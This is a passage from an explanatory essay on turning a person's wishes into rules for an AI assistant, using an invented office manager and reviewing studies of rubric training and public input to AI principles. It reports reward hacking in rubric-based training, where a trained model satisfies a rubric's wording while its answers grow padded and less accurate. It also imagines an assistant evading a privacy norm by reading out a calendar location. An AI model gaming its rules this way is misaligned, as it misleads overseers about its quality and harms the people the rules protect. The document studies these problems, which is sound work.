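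Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they thought acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Dana might do the same in a test, and the drafter would then not see that Dana's judgement had changed.

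Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depended on the particular answers people saw. Their study was short and covered mostly one task, so it can't confirm this. People did revise their criteria during the study, but no items were repeated, so we can't tell how much their grades would have changed even without those revisions.

Later work mostly agrees that people revise their criteria as they go. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) reports that some of its 15 participants broadened their written criteria during evaluation and others added exclusions. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among experts and lay users, but questions whether they are genuine. Some themes became less common after people saw outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. If so, a criterion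 that Dana drops halfway through a test may still matter to her.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled test. In it, 63 researchers rated research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart, without being told that one idea appeared in both. Ratings of that idea's overall quality had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect repetition. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. There was no detectable change in how much the researchers weighted qualities such as originality and clarity.

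This is fairly encouraging for written rules, because it suggests that what people care about changes less than their verdicts on particular cases. But these are group averages, and individuals may have changed in opposite directions. The ratings also varied so much that the researchers could be confident a change in one person's score was real only if it was at least about 4.4 points.

Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. They conclude that fitting a system to one round of ratings produces only temporary gains. The evidence for this is limited, because the corrected result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of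 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round, and this would help with Dana too. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used the same design for choices about who should receive a kidney, repeating some scenarios in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The drafter can repeat five early messages at the end of Dana's test. If several of her answers change in the same direction, her standard has probably changed, since slips tend to go in both directions. Dana then chooses which standard she wants and grades the earlier messages again.

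It may also help to let Dana practise first. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Dana could grade 20 messages that don't count towards the score, so that much of the change in her judgement happens before the test begins.

### Adding criteria while a system is learning

When developers train a model on written criteria, its behaviour changes and new faults appear that no criterion covers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) presents OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria as these faults appear. A rubric here is a list of weighted criteria for one question.

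1. The current model and an earlier version each answer the question eight times.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns those differences into new criteria with weights, and the software removes duplicates. About eight criteria usually remain.
4. A grader scores the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and training favours the higher scores.

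For example, a rubric for a chemistry question might reward any answer that says carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers could both earn full marks even though one adds a true but irrelevant fact about solubility. Comparing the two could produce a criterion against padding.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason to look for missing criteria. Let $g_U$ be the average training update if the reward included everything that matters, $g_R$ the update from the written rubric alone, and $w_I$ the weights of the unwritten criteria. Then

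$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in its parameters. The last factor is the total weight of whatever the rubric leaves out, so writing down more of what matters lowers the limit on how far training can go wrong. This holds only if people care about the new criteria. In OnlineRubrics, a language model proposes them without asking a person.

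The paper reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone. The biggest benchmark gain was on AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after a correction for answer length, so much of the gain may reflect longer answers. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the win rate rose from 52.4% to 56.5%. Accuracy rose by about two points on a set of difficult science questions and by less than one point on school mathematics.

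Dana's drafter can use the comparison step without any training. Whenever the assistant gets a new model, a second model could compare the new replies with the old ones and list differences that no rule covers. These would only be candidate rules until Dana decides which of them matter.

### Testing a system trained on the rules

Dana's test so far covers only the rules. If a developer also trains an assistant to score well on them, the assistant needs its own test, because it can learn to satisfy a rule's wording without serving its purpose. For example, an assistant rewarded for acknowledging every client within a day might send the same person "We've got your message" five times, which would follow the rule each time but leave the client feeling ignored.

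Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. During training, one model graded Qwen's answers against a rubric. Three stronger models checked the grades but had no influence on training, so the researchers could separate the grader's errors from gaps in the rubric.

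With a weak grader, grading errors became steadily more common during training. The researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, about a third of all errors, was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. Dana's rule for "a short acknowledgement with no price and no date" has three requirements, so a grader should check each one separately.

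Using a better grader did not fix gaps in the rubric. In the medical test with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but when the same judges compared answers without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for concision, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for accuracy.

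This probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test rubrics with a different balance. All the judges were language models, so they may penalise long answers more than patients would. Still, the same judges reached opposite verdicts on the same answers with and without the rubric, which is hard to explain if the rubric captured everything they otherwise rewarded.

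Researchers have proposed several defences. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the criteria before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them in response to the model's errors while keeping the original requirements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. It also tracks gaming by monitoring the gap between the scores that the training grader and a stronger grader give the same answers.

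Dana should be the stronger grader for her assistant. She reads a sample of the trained assistant's real replies without seeing the rules and marks any she would not have wanted to send. If the assistant's score on the rules keeps rising but her approval doesn't, the assistant is learning to exploit the rules' wording. The risk is smaller when the rules are only in a prompt, because the model isn't rewarded for finding loopholes. The risk grows again if the software generates many drafts and sends the one that scores best.

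### When to reword, interview again or give up

The transcript baseline helps to separate a drafting problem from a gap in the interview. If the model decides a message correctly from the transcript but wrongly from the rules, Dana gave the answer in the interview but the drafter didn't capture it, so the rule needs rewording. Rewording is also the likely remedy when the same model decides differently on different runs, or when several disagreements depend on how one word, such as "plain", is read. The drafter should rerun earlier cases after each change, as Adaptive CLIPR does automatically.

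If the rules and the transcript both fail on the same kind of message, such as repeated acknowledgements, Dana probably never said what she wanted, so rewording the rules won't help. The interviewer needs to ask her about that kind of message, starting with the ones that caused the trouble. Another interview is also worthwhile if her answers to repeated questions have all shifted in the same direction.

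Rules are probably not worth saving if each new exception fixes one message and breaks another, or if they still do no better than the bare request after two or three rounds. Dana's consistency matters too. If she repeats only 60% of her decisions about how warm a reply should be, even perfect rules would agree with her about 72% of the time, and it would be hard to distinguish good rules from mediocre ones with a test of 40 messages. In that case, the assistant can write the drafts and Dana can decide which to send.

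## Turning personal wishes into rules that bind other people

Clients keep ringing Dana, the invented office manager, to ask when Tom or Ruth is free, so she also tells the interviewer, "I want clients to be able to see everyone's calendar." She says the same a week later. A rule that sends clients a link to all the calendars would match her answers on every held-out message. But it would also show clients Ruth's entry for "hospital, 9:30" on alternate Tuesdays and the names of the other clients Tom is meeting.

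Dana wants clients to see the calendars, but however accurately the interviewer recorded that wish, it doesn't follow that the assistant must show clients the calendars. That rule affects nine other people. Testing it against Dana's judgement can't reveal this problem, because the problem lies in her judgement.

To turn a personal wish into a rule that binds other people, the drafter has to find out how the rule would affect them. Ruth would lose control over who knows she is ill, and Tom's clients would learn about each other. The drafter also has to check existing duties, such as confidentiality clauses, the law on personal data, and Dana's own rule about colleagues' health. Then someone with the authority to decide has to accept the rule. Dana can open her own calendar to clients, but she probably has no right to publish Ruth's appointments. This is easy to miss because her account may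 well have permission to open every calendar in the office, and the assistant would inherit that permission.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should aim at normative standards that suit its social role and that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed. They think the trouble starts with treating people's preferences as the target instead. In their view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

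They argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is only a product of what matters to someone. Preferences also change, sometimes because a person has learned something or got used to having little choice, and it is then unclear which version the system should serve. Some preferences are unacceptable however settled they are, such as an angry user's wish to hurt someone.

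Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already rely on standards without calling them standards. People who label answers for a reward model usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it themselves. In a hypothetical survey, most users say they would like a model that can generate copyrighted stories. That may be good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should generate them. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and Ruth could have one over her calendar for much the same reason.

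Their ideal assistant admits that it may not know what its user wants, and leaves hard choices to the user. It also respects other people's preferences and values, so it wouldn't simply send out the link. But the ideal doesn't settle whether clients may see that Ruth is busy at 9:30 if the entry has no title, so somebody still has to ask her.

The best reply to the critique is that people still need to ask about wishes, even if wishes are not the target, because they serve as proposals for a standard and as evidence of what each person could accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely grant this, calling elicited preferences "information" about what people care about and "proxies" for their values. They also accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, and sorting Dana's newsletters is surely just as narrow.

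Dana's wish is useful as a proposal, since nobody would have discussed the calendars without it. It shows that the phone calls bother Dana, but not what Ruth could accept. Ruth's own answer could also be misleading. If Dana writes Ruth's appraisals, Ruth may say she doesn't mind because objecting would be awkward. Her consent is good evidence only if refusing would do her little harm.

The reply also requires that someone other than Dana be able to reject a wish she really has. A drafter who turns every accurately recorded wish into a rule is treating wishes as the target, even if the drafter calls them evidence.

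People may never reach agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow the norms people would hypothetically agree on. They also suggest that people could run separate systems when one person's system hardly affects anyone else. Relying on hypothetical agreement gives a lot of power to whoever predicts it. If an assistant concludes that Ruth would have agreed, it has decided for her, even though in an office of ten it could easily ask her.

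### Following a norm only to the letter

An agreed norm can still fail if the system applies it too literally. Suppose the office decides that the assistant must never show a client the title of a calendar entry. The assistant could still read the entry's location and tell the client that Ruth is at the hospital until eleven. Some critics of the norm-based approach conclude that norms contribute little compared with an understanding of their purpose, and that learning this purpose is much the same problem as learning human values. They add that people wrote the norms for other people, whose shared habits and limits didn't need spelling out. A society of octopuses, for example, probably couldn't live by human rules, even after studying humans closely.

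Defenders of the approach distinguish three levels of compliance. Mere compliance follows the text. Wilful compliance also follows terms that everyone takes as implied, as a good builder does when the contract leaves something out. Enlightened compliance follows the principles behind a norm, which may mean revising it. The defenders propose that a system consider several readings of a norm, assign a probability to each, and ask people when it is unsure. It could also point out norms that conflict or no longer make sense, but people would decide whether to change them.

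Much of the protection does come from interpretation, as the critics say, but a written norm gives people something to appeal to. Ruth can point to the rule about titles and explain why mentioning the hospital defeats its purpose. That would be much harder with a learned estimate of everyone's preferences. Asking helps only if the question goes to the right person, so when the assistant is unsure whether a location reveals too much, it should ask Ruth, even though Dana is its user. None of this would stop a system that complies only until it is powerful enough to disobey, which is a separate problem.

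### Voting on principles

Ten people can discuss a calendar, but a developer with millions of users needs a more formal procedure. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the public to write the principles for a model trained by Constitutional AI. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The process had five steps:

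1. Participants used Polis, a platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with.
2. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and demands that training couldn't meet, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.
3. Software grouped people who voted alike and found two opinion groups.
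4. The researchers selected statements with broad support in both groups, merged similar ones, and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".
5. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, keeping everything else the same.

To select the statements, they used a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

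A statement's consensus score is the product of the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees with it. The cut-off was 0.723, which gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A statement with 85% support in both groups would just miss it. Even with unanimous support in one group, a statement needed about 72% in the other.

The score therefore protects a minority that votes as a group, but it protects a lone objector much less. Suppose the software divides Dana's office into opinion groups of six and four people. If only Ruth, one of the four, objects to open calendars, the score is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 and the statement passes. Caputo calls the process a kind of majority rule, which fairly describes it from Ruth's position.

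The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. However, its answers to political questions matched Americans' opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less closely for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's principles about impartiality. If so, the result supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because participants wanted an impartial assistant more than one that shared their views.

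Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. Each person also voted, on average, on fewer than one in six of the 275 statements, so the outcome for some statements near the cut-off could easily have been different.

### Asking for the values behind an answer

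Participants in a Polis vote can agree with a statement such as "The AI should be fun" without revealing much about what they value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) therefore asks people what they pay attention to when they make a choice, and counts something as a value only if it matters for more than practical reasons. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place that suits an intimate conversation is a value, while needing the restaurant to be open is only practical.

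The participants were 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If the participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the slogan protected, or about a time when they had lived by it. GPT-4 wrote the result on a "values card" that the participant could edit, and 97% of participants completed one.

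Participants then read stories about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and voted on whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers linked the first value to the second for that context. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's rank.

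Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. For the abortion question, the researchers looked at "informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This result matters for people like Ruth, whose experience is rare in her office, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

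The stories are a weakness of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so the votes partly measure how convincing the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say more research is needed on how much a story can sway people. They also had not yet tested a model trained on the graph.

The interview questions would be useful in Dana's office even without the graph. If the interviewer asks what she pays attention to when a client rings about Tom, she might say, "Whether they feel fobbed off." An assistant can try to keep clients from feeling that way without showing anyone a calendar.

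### Letting the public set aims and experts write rules

Dana's wish also contains a prediction that open calendars would stop the phone calls. She may be wrong, and so may anyone who votes for a rule because of what they expect it to achieve. In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), the public decides which outcomes and values matter, and experts write the rules they think will best achieve them.

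The researchers tried this on three kinds of mental-health question, from general information to high-risk cases. For each kind, about 300 members of the US public took part in an online dialogue, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements with broad support. Seven mental-health experts refined the objectives, then about 300 people voted on them. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the segment of the population that liked it least. The experts then helped produce 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.

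Support for the final sets of objectives was 96% to 98%, and at least 92% in every segment measured. A model then graded 65 answers against the rules. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' judgements of whether the answers served the objectives.

The near-unanimous support is less impressive than it sounds, because few people oppose broad aims and the procedure removes any that lack wide support. An earlier process that produced a policy on mental health got 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating aims from predictions explains the difference, but the separation may also have moved some disagreements into the rules, which the public never voted on. For example, an expert writing a rule about someone at risk still has to decide how much weight to give that person's privacy. Because mental-health experts both shaped the rules and judged the answers, the high correlation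 doesn't show that the public would have judged them the same way.

The separation works well for the calendars. Dana's colleagues would probably agree that clients should get a meeting time quickly and shouldn't learn anything private about the staff. Open calendars achieve only the first aim. If the assistant offers a client three meeting times when Ruth is free, it achieves both.

### Public input to a company's own rules

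OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes an exercise that led to changes in the Spec.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, they ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

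The 80% is hard to interpret because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges. The model might have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. Running it without the Spec, as in the baseline test of Dana's rules, would show how much the Spec contributed.

OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against the reasons participants had given. The researcher inferred that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response if many more people take part.

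OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, deferring others and setting others aside. Its reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. The reviewers could turn down a wish that people really had, so the process treated wishes as evidence. But OpenAI, which would be subject to any restriction, also judged that evidence, and it didn't check the final proposals with participants.

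### What averaging loses

Developers already average people's wishes when they train one reward model on many people's choices. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their rank and ignores how strongly anyone feels. They also discuss a theoretical argument for averaging, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the system's, follow the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. If people also share the same beliefs, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

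$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

With equal weights, small benefits to many people can outweigh a serious harm to one. In an invented calculation for Dana's office, open calendars are worth 1 to each of nine people and −5 to Ruth. The total is 4, which favors opening the calendars. The calculation also assumes that one unit means the same to Tom as to Ruth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such comparisons need a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. One alternative is to give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. That would protect Ruth but also let anyone block almost anything.

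Averaging also only compares options people have already thought of. If offering three free times is worth 0.8 to each of the ten people, the total is 8, twice that of open calendars, and nobody is worse off. But somebody has to find that option first, by asking Dana why she wants the calendars open.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that an average discards context, which matters because a value that suits a small town may not suit a city. They also argue that people's values improve with experience, so the most popular value may not be the wisest. Their own links depend on majority votes, although each vote is about one comparison in one context.

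Konya and colleagues' method has averages in it too. It scores an answer by

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_r w_r f_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $f_r$ runs from −1 if the answer breaks rule *r* to 1 if it follows it. The weight $w_r$ is the share of experts who think the rule helps an objective minus the share who think it hurts, averaged over all the objectives. Suppose there are 15 objectives. If every expert thinks a privacy rule helps one of them and doesn't affect the others, its weight is only 0.07. If 40% of experts think a rule about prompt replies helps each objective, and none think it hurts, its weight is 0.40. An answer that is prompt but reveals Ruth's hospital visit would then score about 0.71 out of 1. The researchers suggest that future work should account for how rules interact, but a privacy rule like this one should probably be a prohibition and not part of an average.

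### When disagreement remains

People may still disagree after any of these procedures. The last column applies each one to the invented office, where only Ruth objects to open calendars.

| Procedure | What happens to the disagreement | Likely result for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Statements below the cut-off are left out. If accepted principles conflict, the model makes the trade-off. | Open calendars pass the vote, and the model weighs them against any principle about privacy. |
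| Klingefjord and colleagues | The graph gives no recommendation between the values, which happened about 4% of the time. Circular rankings need separate models or another method, such as voting. | Her value stays in the graph, but the model may have to choose. |
| Konya and colleagues | Objectives without broad support are left out. The researchers leave conflicting wishes to future work. | Privacy probably survives as an objective, and experts decide what it requires. |
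| OpenAI | The company chooses the default and leaves disagreements among participants to future research. | She gets the company's default. |

A rule list should include a default for matters on which people haven't agreed. If the rules don't cover whether clients may see Ruth's calendar, the assistant still has to respond when one asks, and its response will probably depend on its training. The default for personal information should be to keep it private, because the office can share a calendar later but can't undo having shared it.

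A group also needs to decide on some protections before it votes. Under majority rule, 60% of people could vote to exploit the other 40%, while requiring unanimity might produce no rules at all. In Dana's office, one protection could be that people can't vote to reveal a colleague's health information.

The drafter takes Dana's reason to her colleagues, along with the idea of offering free times. They accept this rule:

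> When a client asks to meet a colleague, offer three times when that colleague is free. Do not show the calendar or explain why other times are unavailable.

Tom still objects to one detail. He wants the assistant to leave his Friday afternoons out, and Dana wants them included. Their manager has authority over working hours, so she decides that Fridays stay in for three months, records Tom's objection, and sets a date to review the decision. Dana can't change this rule by herself, though she can change how the assistant sorts her newsletters whenever she likes.
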